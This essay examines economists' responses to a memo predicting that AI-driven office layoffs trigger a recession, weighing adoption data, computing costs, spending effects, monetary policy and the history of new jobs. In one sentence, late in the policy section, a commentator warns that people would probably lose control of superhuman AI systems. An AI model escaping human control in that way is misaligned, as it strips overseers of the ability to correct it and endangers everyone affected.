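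Daily use has since grown faster than he suggested, at least in Gallup surveys. It rose from 8% to 10% of employees between the second and third quarters of 2025, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. By February 2026 it was 13%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Gallup finished that survey five days before Flight's note came out, but the result became public only in April. In May the figure was 15%, almost double the share in the second quarter of 2025, according to statistics collected by the technology company HatchWorks.

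The broader figures from the Real-Time Population Survey also kept rising. The table takes them from Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, and from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
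| Work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved by AI | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging the scenario. If employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, 2.2% of hours would amount to about 3.6 million jobs, roughly a third of the 10.2 million implied by the memo's unemployment rate. The saving is approximate because workers estimate it themselves, and employers rarely cut a job because a worker saves ten minutes. But the gap between current use and the scenario is still smaller than Flight's flat line suggests.

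None of these surveys can measure replacement directly, because only people with jobs answer the questions about work. If a company closed its billing department and gave the work to AI agents, the former clerks would drop out of the figures. A count of daily users also gives the same weight to an engineer who runs ten agents at once and a manager who asks a chatbot to shorten an email. In *Elastic Expectations* (August 2026), Flight examined AI spending, using data from the payments company Ramp on more than 70,000 firms. Since October 2023, monthly AI spending per employee had risen by $6,542 at the top 1% of firms and by $9.63 at the median firm. A survey question about daily use would miss most of that growth.

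Estimates of AI adoption vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a Census Bureau finding that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. The corresponding figure for workers was 41%. TechInformed reported a third survey, of senior executives, in which firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. One reason for the gap is that a company with 50,000 staff counts once in a survey of firms and 50,000 times in an estimate of the workforce. HatchWorks gives a more recent figure for firms of 19.8%, but the memo's layoffs happen mainly at big employers, so the low share of firms is weaker evidence against its scenario than it appears.

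Worker surveys don't all agree either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one, by Hartley and colleagues, that found falling use at work, and two that found continued growth towards 50%. The depth of use still supports Flight's argument. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But less than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who do them.

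### The S-curve

Flight expects adoption to follow an S-curve, as it has for earlier technologies. A few firms start slowly because the technology is expensive and little around it is ready. Adoption speeds up as costs fall, then levels off when the remaining firms have less to gain. The usual formula is

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where A is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the level at which adoption stops, r sets the speed and m is the date of the midpoint. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K. Before that the curve looks almost exponential, so people who extend the early trend predict far too much. Flight accuses financial markets of this mistake.

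The formula can't predict where the curve will level off, which is what matters for the scenario. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the share of workers using AI grew by 3.4 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, then by 2.7 and 1.8 points in the next two quarters. If that slowdown marks the curve's midpoint, adoption would level off at nearly 80% of workers. But a few quarters of survey data are too noisy to rely on, and a temporary slowdown would look the same. The number of users can also level off while each user gives AI more and more work. The scenario requires AI to take about one office job in eight, which could happen even on an S-curve that levels off at one in four.

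Flight makes a more original point about AI that helps to build better AI. Its abilities may grow faster and faster, but he thinks commentators wrongly assume that the economy will adopt it in the same way. "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption", he writes, since firms still need equipment, energy, permits and reorganisation. Usage figures from 2026 fit this distinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Data Insights* that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. Over the year to the second quarter, the share of American workers using AI for their jobs rose by only ten percentage points.

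However, better AI could speed up its own adoption, because some of what holds firms back is office work that AI may learn to do, such as cleaning up old data and connecting new software to old. It would help less with the legal liability, regulation and lack of trust that Flight also mentions.

### The cost ceiling

The note's main economic argument is that replacing office workers on a large scale would raise the price of computing. It would take far more computing than AI uses now, and chips, data centres and electricity take time to add. Once AI costs more than a person for some task, firms would stop replacing people for that task.

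A firm saves money by giving a task to AI when

c × p < w

where c is the amount of computing the task needs, p is the price of a unit of computing and w is the cost of having a person do it. Suppose an hour of office work costs $50, and AI can do the same work with 10 units of computing at $2 each. AI costs $20, so the firm uses it. If thousands of firms do the same and the price of computing triples to $6, AI costs $60 and the person is cheaper. The break-even price is w/c, or $5. A harder task that needs 30 units breaks even at $1.67, so people would have kept that one even at the original price.

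The argument is sound, but the ceiling limits automation without reversing it. If computing gets scarce, its price settles near the level at which AI and people cost the same for the last task firms automate. Firms still use AI for all the tasks that need less computing. The ceiling also moves with wages. If the memo's displaced workers accept $30 an hour instead of $50, the break-even price for the first task falls from $5 to $3. Pay cuts would therefore save some jobs, but they would also worsen the displacement spiral.

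The ceiling fails when c, the computing needed per task, falls faster than the number of tasks grows. Total demand for computing is the number of tasks multiplied by c. If firms hand over three times as many tasks while c falls from 10 units to 2, total demand drops by 40% and does not push the price up. Even at $6 a unit, the hour of work would then cost only $12. New chips raise the limit further. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so the number of tasks could have grown that much even if the models had not improved.

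Evidence suggests that costs per task are falling very fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI, covers five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. It estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the $20 task in the example would cost about $1.50 after one year. A task for which AI costs ten times as much as a person would cost the same as a person in about 11 months.

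An exam question is easier to price than office work, where a firm also pays for failed attempts and for an employee to check the result. These additional costs probably fall more slowly. The decline also slows, from an annual rate of 75-fold when AI first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. At the slower rate, the tenfold disadvantage would take about a year and a half to disappear. One reader objected that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss, so prices may have fallen further than costs. These are fair reasons to discount the 13-fold figure, but even a much slower decline would matter over the scenario's 28 months.

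### Why AI bills rose while prices fell

In April Flight gave a more technical reason for expecting high costs. He wrote that the computing a task requires grows with the square of its complexity. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each new one it takes account of everything already in front of it. For a text of n tokens, the number of these look-backs is roughly

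1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

so a task ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many. An agent that works for hours, calls other programs and goes back over its mistakes builds up a very long text. In practice only part of a model's computing grows this way, and developers limit it by storing intermediate results or summarising earlier steps. Flight states the square as a rule but gives no measurements of it.

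Even if he is right, falling prices would make AI cheaper than people for longer tasks. Suppose AI can do a one-hour task for $1 and its cost grows with the square of the task's length, while a person costs $50 an hour. A ten-hour task then costs $100 with AI and $500 with a person, and people become cheaper only for tasks of more than 50 hours. If the cost of AI falls 13-fold, that threshold rises to 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Firms can also divide long projects into shorter ones.

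Flight's practical example was Uber, whose chief technology officer said that his AI budget was "blown away already". The remark appeared on 14 April, when 28.5% of the year had passed, so Flight calculated that Uber was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. The example shows that AI can be expensive, but a company that uses up a year's AI budget in 15 weeks is also adopting AI much faster than it expected. That is evidence against Flight's February claim that there was little sign of acceleration.

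*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rises three- to 18-fold. Epoch AI is describing the first trend and Flight the second. The first matters more for routine office work, because processing an insurance claim will not be much harder in 2028 than in 2026. Once AI can do such a task, firms can wait for the price to fall. The cost of the best models matters for work that AI has only just become able to do, but it is likely to delay replacement there by a year or two at most.

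Flight's later notes give the best evidence on what firms do when AI gets expensive. In June, he reported that companies were cutting back after unexpectedly large bills, and that Microsoft was cancelling subscriptions to the coding agent Claude Code (Citadel Securities, 2026). He also saw signs that users were moving to cheaper models. The February argument left out this option and assumed that a firm facing expensive AI would go back to human labour. Many tasks don't need the best model, so a firm can often use a cheaper one instead.

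By August, average token prices had fallen 40% since the end of June, while rental prices for AI chips had recovered from their June lows. Flight concluded that cheaper AI was creating enough new use to keep the chips in demand. He was probably right. The ceiling does not hold in this case, because the price of using AI fell while the price of computing stayed firm. In July alone, AI spending per employee rose 49% at the top 1% of firms and 9% at the median firm.

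The scenario would still need a great deal of computing. If its 10.2 million lost jobs paid an average of $100,000 a year and firms spent 50 cents on AI for each dollar of pay they saved, as in the memo's example, they would spend about $510 billion a year on AI. The largest cloud companies took in $106.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $425 billion at an annual rate, and their revenue was growing by 43% a year. Two more years of such growth would add about $440 billion. At current prices, the scenario's AI spending would exceed all of that growth. If the cost per task falls even threefold over those two years, the spending would equal less than half of it.

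### Five conditions for a collapse in demand

Flight ends with five conditions that he says must all hold for AI to cause a lasting fall in demand. Most of them are stricter than necessary.

1. **Adoption accelerates markedly.** This is necessary for the memo's dates. The share of work hours saved grew by about a third of a percentage point a year and would reach only about 3% by June 2028 at that pace, while the scenario's job losses come to 6% of employment. Slower displacement could still reduce spending, but workers and governments would have longer to adjust.
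2. **AI replaces nearly all labour.** This is not necessary. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 with the great majority of people still in work.
3. **Governments do not respond with taxes or spending.** A response that is too small or too late would be enough. Flight expects democracies to act, but in the memo Congress is still arguing about its two bills when unemployment passes 10%.
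4. **Investment absorbs almost none of the lost spending.** It only has to absorb too little.
5. **Computing can expand without limit.** The scenario needs enough computing for the jobs it eliminates, and cheaper models reduce that amount every year.

Earlier in the same note, Flight gives a better version of the condition, in which labour income falls without a compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand. If "compensating" means offsetting the whole loss, this is close to the correct condition, and it requires neither near-total automation nor unlimited computing. Like Yared at the White House, Flight also objects on accounting grounds that demand cannot collapse while measured output rises.

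## Krugman, Cowen and Albrecht: whether lost salaries reduce total spending

Flight's accounting objection was one version of a reply that several economists gave in the week after the memo. When a company stops paying a worker, either its customers pay less or somebody else receives the money. AI could therefore ruin many people without reducing the country's total spending. This reply matters more than the arguments about slow adoption because, if correct, it rules out the displacement spiral even if AI takes office jobs as fast as Citrini Research imagines. The reply is right about income, but it shows less about spending than its supporters thought.

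### Lower prices and the people who gain

Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel prize in economics, compares the reaction to the memo with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He could be persuaded that AI will disrupt as many businesses as the memo predicts, but he is "quite sure" that the rest is wrong. He agrees that investors and workers who lose out will cut their spending. But he argues that if AI makes firms much more productive, prices will fall, and people who keep their jobs will be able to buy more with the same pay.

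He can't think of a case in which a new technology wrecked an industry and caused a general crisis while it spread. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years, and the technology boom of the 1990s brought on a recession only when it ended. These are small tests, since video shops employed far too few people to drag down national spending. He also reads the memo as a story about middlemen such as the delivery company DoorDash, and writes that it doesn't stress the replacement of workers. His reply fits the middlemen well, because DoorDash's customers and drivers gain what it loses, but it fits the displacement spiral less well, because the spiral starts with layoffs.

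The journalist Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, applies the same argument to a married couple, both nurses, who keep their jobs. They pay less for insurance and holidays, and save 2 to 3% when they buy a house. They spend the savings on renovating their home, or on six weeks of summer camp for their children instead of three. This spending creates jobs, though nobody would trace those jobs back to AI. Even with unemployment at 10.2%, most people would be in the nurses' position.

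The nurses do worse than that in the memo, because pay after inflation falls for most of 2026 in both white-collar and blue-collar work, and Citrini Research counts health care as blue-collar. Citrini never explains how real pay can fall while so many things get cheaper. Either wages would have to fall faster than prices, or other prices, such as rent and electricity, would have to rise.

The scenario eliminates 10.2 million jobs. If those jobs paid $100,000 on average, lower prices would have to save the roughly 130 million US households an average of nearly $8,000 a year each to make up for the lost pay. That is around a tenth of what an average household spends. A household that spends $5,000 a year on insurance would save at most $1,000 if its premiums fell by the memo's 15 to 20%. Cheaper insurance and delivery won't make up for the lost pay, but an AI good enough to take that many jobs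 might also lower other prices by enough to do so.

### Following one company's $30 million

In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noah Smith (2026) takes no side on the memo's claim about which firms and jobs AI will disrupt. He objects to its claim about the whole economy because the memo has no explicit model, so readers cannot see what it assumes about how the economy works or tell exactly why the economy crashes in its scenario. The objection is fair, though most of the memo's critics argued without a model too.

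In the memo's example, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Staff lose $30 million. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices. The gains equal the loss, as the critics argue.

The next step is to ask how much of the money each group spends. A month before the memo, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, used propensities to consume of 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners of capital. He chose them to illustrate the point that rich people spend a smaller part of any extra dollar. Suppose customers behave like workers, and whatever AI suppliers and shareholders gain goes to owners. In millions of dollars, at the old prices, household consumption then changes by

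−0.9 × 30 + 0.2 × (gain to AI suppliers + gain to shareholders) + 0.9 × (saving to customers)

In the table's last two rows, AI costs the company $7 million a year instead of $20 million, as it might in Rajan's competitive market.

| Who gains from the lost $30 million | AI suppliers | Shareholders | Customers | Change in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive AI, company keeps its saving | 15 | 15 | 0 | −21 |
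| Expensive AI, company cuts prices | 15 | 0 | 15 | −10.5 |
| Cheap AI, company keeps its saving | 2 | 28 | 0 | −21 |
| Cheap AI, company cuts prices | 2 | 0 | 28 | −1.4 |

Consumption falls in every row, because every row moves money from people who spend most of it to people who spend less. Whether total spending falls depends on what happens elsewhere. Write L for the lost pay, m for the share of it that workers would have spent, g for the average share that the gainers spend, and R for any rise in investment, government purchases and exports minus imports. Total spending falls at first if

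R < L × (m − g)

Other spending has to rise by 70 cents for each dollar of lost pay in the first row, but by only 5 cents in the last. Krugman's argument therefore works well if AI is cheap and firms compete hard, but badly if either the suppliers or the shareholders keep the money.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, thinks a firm would replace $100 of labour with $70 of AI for at most a month or two before the price fell to $7, and then to 70 cents. Citrini Research supports his point when it writes in the memo that an AI agent can do the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, or about 1.3% of her salary. At that rate the company could replace $30 million of staff for $400,000 a year, but in the memo's example it pays an extra $15 million. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the company also uses AI for much work that its staff never did.

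Cheap AI alone doesn't keep consumption from falling. In the third row, the company has no serious competitors, so its shareholders keep the saving and consumption falls by as much as before. Barro overlooks this when he writes that firms and consumers buy AI because it saves them money, so the gains can't end up with a few people. In the first row, the company has good reason to buy AI because it saves $15 million, but its customers get none of that money.

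The model probably understates how much AI suppliers spend. They pay builders, electricians and power companies, and they invest. If they put all $15 million into new data centres, total spending falls by $9 million when the company keeps its own saving, and rises by $1.5 million when it cuts prices. So a boom in AI investment can prevent the slump, at least while that investment keeps growing.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) contains a harsher test, because the only money that comes back in it is what owners spend out of their own savings on labour. To replace the lost demand, they must spend at least the following share of those savings:

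λ(1 − η)w / (w − c)

Here w is the pay that AI replaces, c is the cost of the AI, λ is the share of their income that workers would have spent, and η is the fraction of their income that they recover in new jobs. The memo's product manager recovers a quarter, so η = 0.25. With w = 30, c = 15 and λ = 0.9, owners would need to spend $1.35 for each dollar they save, which they can't do. If AI costs only an extra $2 million, they would need to spend 72 cents, which is possible but far above the 20 cents that Imas assumes.

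In another estimate of what owners spend, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that a dollar of AI profits that investors have built into share prices adds about 1.6 cents to consumption. If shares are worth 20 times annual profit, an extra dollar of annual profit adds $20 to their value and therefore 32 cents to consumption. That is a little more than Imas assumes, and would shrink the gap in the first row from $21 million to about $17 million.

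### Say's law

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gives the most sweeping reply. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, he answers "No", even if AI improves faster than he expects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.

Cowen relies on Say's law, which holds that producing things generates the income to buy them, so an economy as a whole can't produce more than people are able to buy. He applies this to AI by asking where AI companies' revenue would come from. He argues that AI can't produce many new goods and earn billions for its owners unless prices are low enough for most people to buy a lot.

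This argument is persuasive about where the economy ends up, because AI companies can't get rich forever by serving firms that have no customers. It is less convincing about the two years the memo covers. In the memo, AI suppliers earn money that other firms would otherwise spend on wages. A retailer with falling sales can keep buying AI as long as each dollar spent on it saves more than a dollar in wages, so its AI suppliers can prosper for some time while it loses customers.

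Say's law also combines an accounting fact with a guess about behaviour. Finviz, a financial website, quotes MacDonell, a critic of the memo, as saying that income must accrue to someone "who is likely to spend it". Accounting guarantees that someone receives the income, but not that they will spend it.

Cowen gives reasons to expect people to keep spending. He thinks the new products would be too good to resist, even if fast-falling prices might tempt people to hold on to their money and eat vegetables from the garden. He also thinks people would buy early, because an extra purchase will mean less to them once everything is plentiful. Finally, he invokes the Pigou effect, in which falling prices make people's savings worth more, so they spend more. This can hold even for someone who has lost a job for good.

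Debt has the opposite effect. If prices and wages fall by 10%, a $400,000 mortgage becomes as hard to repay as one of $444,000 was before. This shifts wealth from borrowers to lenders, and because borrowers usually spend more of each dollar, falling prices can reduce spending in a country where many households owe a lot. Cowen also doesn't answer the memo's point that the remaining office workers save more because they fear layoffs, and better products may not persuade them to spend.

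Cowen also doubts that the owners of AI would collect all the gains, since profit goes to whoever controls what is scarce. If energy and data centres are scarce, the regions that have them will grow rich and people will need to move there. They might move too slowly, as they did when industry left the Rust Belt of the American Midwest. Cowen takes that problem seriously and does not promise that everyone will be happy with the outcome, but he denies that it would amount to a collapse in demand.

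### Whether Ghost GDP makes sense

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, makes the accounting argument in its purest form. He writes that ghost GDP is "not a thing", since every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income. If a cluster of computer chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan, someone still owns the output and earns the revenue. If labour's share of income were 46% instead of 56%, the shift would be massive, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who would spend part of it and save the rest, which would finance investment. He calls the hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres "the opposite of a demand collapse".

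Albrecht also accuses the memo of having GDP rise while every kind of spending falls, which the national accounts rule out. The memo doesn't contain this error. In its fictional boom of 2026, AI investment is strong enough to outweigh weakening consumer spending, and when the recession arrives in 2027, real GDP falls. Both outcomes are consistent with the accounts, in which all output is someone's income.

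Citrini Research invites the objection with some careless writing. It writes in its memo that in 2028, well into the recession, "the output is still there" but no longer reaches households. This is partly defensible, because productivity can rise in a recession. If employment is 6% lower and output 2% lower, each remaining worker produces about 4% more. But the country as a whole produces less than before, so some of the output is gone.

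The more serious problem is Albrecht's step from saving to investment. If we leave out government and trade, saving always equals investment in the national accounts, but only because unsold stock counts as investment whether or not the firm meant to hold it.

In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, households consume 80 and firms invest 20. Suppose 10 points of income then move from workers to owners, as in the scenario. If workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents, consumption falls by 7, to 73, and saving rises to 27. If firms still want to invest 20, goods worth 7 go unsold. The accounts still balance, but firms don't want the extra inventory, so they produce less. That lowers incomes, which reduces consumption further. The process stops when output has fallen to about 85, where households save the 20 that firms want to invest. Output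 therefore falls by about 15%, even though every dollar of output is somebody's income at each stage.

That is how Imas answered the accounting objection, a month before anyone raised it against the memo. When people try to save more than firms will invest, output itself can fall. A 15% fall is far too large as a forecast, since American output fell by only about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. The calculation leaves out unemployment benefits, taxes, interest rates, and anything people buy because it has become cheaper. Imas himself thinks AI is unlikely to shrink the economy. He expects people to find new things to want and governments to step in before that happens. He thinks a smaller fall in the labour share would slow growth rather than reverse it.

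Data-centre spending could fill only part of the gap. Seven per cent of GDP is about $2 trillion a year, using Albrecht's GDP figure of $28 trillion. In the memo, the largest cloud companies are "still" spending $150 to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, or $600 to $800 billion a year. Albrecht is right that this is enormous, but spending that predates the layoffs is already part of demand, so only the increase can replace lost consumption. Even if all the spending were new, it would cover at most 40% of the gap. A good part of it also pays for chips from Taiwan and South Korea, which adds nothing to American output. This is why those two economies boom in the memo.

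### Prices as the missing brake

Citrini Research calls the displacement spiral a loop with no natural brake. Albrecht replies, "There is a natural brake. It's called prices." When the supply of something rises, its price falls and people buy more of it. When ServiceNow loses revenue, its customers have lower costs. When office work gets cheap, wages adjust until it pays to employ people at something, even if AI is better at everything (the principle of comparative advantage). He concedes that panics and downward spirals happen, but says anyone who predicts one needs to explain specifically why the usual forces fail, and he thinks the memo doesn't.

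The memo argues that firms pay for AI out of the wages they save, so weak sales don't stop them from buying it. Albrecht's argument that lower prices raise demand works better in a single market than across the whole economy. If apples get cheaper, buyers still earn as much as before, so they buy more. If office workers' pay falls, employers want more of them, which protects some jobs. But office workers are also customers, and they now have less to spend, which endangers other jobs.

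Price adjustment also takes time. Employers seldom cut the pay of existing employees, so wages tend to adjust over years, as people change jobs. To keep her old job at the memo's price of $200 a month, the product manager would have to accept a pay cut of almost 99%. Price adjustment can therefore help her only by making another job available, which would take even longer. Albrecht is probably right that price changes would eventually stop the spiral, but they could come too late to prevent a recession in the memo's second year.

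### Krugman's exception

Krugman concedes one way AI could cause a recession. If the firms or workers who lose out from AI are heavily in debt, they may have to cut their spending by much more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence for that.

This is odd, because much of the second half of the memo is about debt, including loans to software firms and office workers' mortgages. Smith goes a little further, describing a financial crisis that starts with failing businesses as one of two "vaguely plausible" ways an AI boom could crash the economy, though he considers both unlikely.

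The product manager shows why debt matters. Suppose her mortgage costs $36,000 a year. Before tax, she had $144,000 left from her old salary of $180,000, and she now has $9,000 left from $45,000. A 75% pay cut has reduced what she can spend on everything else by 94%. In the memo, people like her draw on home-equity loans, retirement savings and credit cards to keep up their payments, and stop buying anything they can postpone.

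Mowshowitz finds the mortgage crisis implausible because house prices would have to fall a long way before these borrowers owed more than their homes were worth, and the memo's numbers support him. A San Francisco buyer who paid 20% down a year earlier would owe 80% of the purchase price on a home still worth 89% of it, so she could sell and repay the bank. But Krugman's exception is about spending, and these borrowers could still hurt the economy by cutting back, on restaurants for example, without missing a payment.

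Spending can also fall short without heavy debt. In the small model above, consumption falls although nobody owes anything, because the losers spend more of each dollar than the winners do. Debt makes the difference larger. Krugman can conclude that spending would hold up anyway only if he assumes that prices fall enough or that someone intervenes.

### What central banks and governments could do

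The obvious candidate is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. When people want to save more than firms want to invest, lower interest rates make saving less attractive and borrowing cheaper. In the memo, markets begin this adjustment by themselves, as the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% in the four months after October 2026. Citrini Research is right that cheap credit can't make a person cheaper than an AI agent, but the Fed can keep spending up without restoring the product manager's old job if it gets other people to build, invest or buy more. Shops would then keep their sales, so weak sales wouldn't cause the next layoffs.

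Lower interest rates stop working in a liquidity trap, when rates are close to zero and people would still rather hold money than spend or invest it. Imas argues that a large enough shift of income to owners could cause one, because the rate needed to balance saving and investment might be lower than the central bank can set. Cowen replies that a trap requires a miserable outlook for both investment and consumption, and a world full of new AI products offers the opposite. He says people would put the Fed's new money into AI-related businesses, among other things.

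The Fed might still have less room to cut rates later. Two days after the memo came out, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook (2026) discussed the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps employment as high as possible without adding to inflation, in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*. She thought that heavy spending on data centres and chips might have pushed the neutral rate above its pre-pandemic level. It could fall again once productivity rises, or if more of the national income goes to well-off people. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, adds that the investment boom may be narrower than it appears from the totals if a handful of large firms collect the profits. Interest rates could therefore be closest to zero just when displaced workers stop spending, which makes Cowen's confidence easier to share for 2026 than for 2028.

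Cook also warned that the Fed might be unable to cure unemployment caused by AI without raising inflation, but she was describing a different problem from the memo's. In her example, growth stays strong and people are out of work because their skills no longer match the available jobs, so extra spending pushes up prices. An economy could have this kind of unemployment for years without the recession the memo describes. In the memo's displacement spiral, spending is too weak and prices are under downward pressure, so the Fed could cut rates without much fear of inflation.

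Mowshowitz disagrees with Cowen that monetary policy alone would be enough, but he thinks the government could easily do the rest by sending people money. This was risky during the pandemic because production was shrinking while households received cheques. In the scenario, AI makes production cheaper and prices fall, so the state could borrow or print what it needs. His larger complaint is that Citrini Research and its critics argue about mortgages and consumer demand while accepting the memo's premise that AI is smarter than almost all humans and runs much of the economy. He thinks people would probably lose control of such systems, with far worse results than a recession.

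To replace consumption worth 7% of GDP, the government would have to pay out nearly 8% of GDP to people who spend 90 cents of each dollar. Added to the 2025 deficit of about 6%, that would bring the total to around 14%, close to the 15% that Citrini Research cites for the pandemic. Tax revenue would fall too, pushing the deficit somewhat higher. In 2020 Congress approved its main relief package within weeks, whereas in the memo's scenario it is still debating a year after the recession began.

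## Bank of America and others: new jobs that cannot yet be named

Government payments could keep displaced workers spending, but wouldn't give them new jobs. Several banks argued that the economy would create those jobs by itself, as it had after earlier waves of technology, even though nobody could yet say what they would be. History supports the banks over the long run, but it gives much less reason to expect the new jobs within the 28 months that the scenario covers.

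### Two banks and the decline of farming

About a week after the memo, Bank of America economists Claudio Irigoyen and Antonio Gabriel said they expected AI to create "new jobs that are even difficult to foresee", according to PYMNTS's *BofA Economists See AI Creating New Types of Jobs*. Displaced workers would move into these jobs, and higher productivity would make some previously unviable businesses profitable (Rajan's example was the internet and influencers). As historical evidence, they cite farming, which employed 40% of Americans in the early 1900s and employs 1% today.

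The two economists add that a big rise in productivity would increase total output even if labour's share of it fell. That is true, but workers as a group gain only if output grows enough to offset their smaller share. If the labour share falls from 56% to 46%, as in the scenario, output must rise by about 22% for workers' total pay to stay the same.

Morgan Stanley's analysts had published a similar note a few days earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won’t let you retire early*, quotes their view that 150 years of new technology, from electrification to the internet, "did not replace labor". Spreadsheets reduced the need for bookkeeping clerks in the 1980s but gave financial analysts time for harder work and led to new financial professions. Unlike Bank of America's economists, Morgan Stanley's analysts name some of the jobs they expect, including chief AI officers,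 smart grid analysts and computational geneticists. They also expect product managers to start building software prototypes with AI tools. The memo's best-known example of a displaced worker is a senior product manager, so the same tools could either expand her job or eliminate it.

People want only so much food. As machines made it cheaper, families spent more on other things, and people who would once have farmed found work producing those things.

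But farming's share of employment fell slowly, by about a third of a percentage point a year. The scenario's losses come to 6% of employment in 28 months, or about 2.6 points a year, which is eight times as fast. Many farmers may never have had to change jobs. The farm share shrank by roughly 3% of its own size each year, and if people work for 40 years, about 2.5% of them retire each year. Retirement could therefore account for most of the decline, as long as farmers' children took other work. The scenario eliminates one office job in eight, or about 5% a year. Even if firms hired nobody, retirement would account for only half of those losses, and young people would then find no office jobs.

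Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, offered a longer history in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When the Industrial Revolution began, the economist David Ricardo welcomed the new machines, but he later decided they would cause mass unemployment. Imas says Ricardo was right about which jobs would disappear. But in 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age who had a job was higher than at any time except around 2000. Ricardo had not foreseen that people would use the money they saved to buy services. Imas argues that economists have been terrible at this kind of forecast, not that the same will happen with AI. His criticism applies to the banks' optimism as well.

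### Counting new work since 1940

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that new jobs replace old ones. It studies new work, meaning occupations and tasks for people that did not exist before or were too rare for the census to list.

Americans describe their jobs to the Census Bureau in their own words. Clerks match each description to an index of about 35,000 job titles. When they keep finding a title that matches none in the index, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is common and distinct enough to add. Autor and his co-authors compared each decade's index with the one before and removed titles that were only new wordings. They didn't count "Software applications developer", for example, because the index already had "Software developer". The titles they kept include "Airplane designer" in 1950, "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Technician,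 fingernail" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010.

They estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs. Bank of America used the 60% figure in a second report on 28 April. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, describes the figure as the report's central argument.

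The figure is probably too high. The census does not publish how many people hold each detailed title, so the economists had to assume that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5% of its workers as doing new work. A follow-up paper, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), uses confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023 to count people directly. It finds 18.3% of workers in titles added since 1970, compared with about a third under the older method. The error may be smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, which have had longer to attract workers.

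The direct count also gives a rough rate at which new work appears. About 30 million people are 18.3% of the 164.5 million Americans employed in January 2026, which is 0.6 million a year over five decades. At that pace, jobs with new titles would take 17 years to absorb as many people as the scenario puts out of work, and would absorb about 1.4 million in 28 months. Some displaced workers could take existing jobs, such as nursing or building. But if most are to find jobs that can't yet be named, those jobs would have to appear several times faster than they have before.

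People in new job titles earned 1.8% more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, whereas Citrini Research writes that new roles pay a fraction of the old ones. The premium was nearly 5% for titles added between 2000 and 2018, and over 9% for those linked to technology. However, new work goes disproportionately to people under 30 and to people with more education, and workers aged 55 to 64 are the least likely to do it. Similarly, in the case of the telephone operators, younger women found other work but many older operators did not.

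### Which technologies create new work

Autor and his co-authors also asked where new work comes from. They compared the text of American patents issued since 1920 with two descriptions of each occupation, one of the tasks workers perform and one of what the occupation produces. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks, because a machine might take them over, and as augmentation if it resembled the output, because it might make that output better or more varied. For example, a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automation for laundry workers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for nail technicians. Many patents fall into both classes or neither.

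New job titles appeared in occupations that inventions heavily augmented. Automation created no new titles and reduced employment in the occupations it affected. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, the economists looked at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier and found the same pattern.

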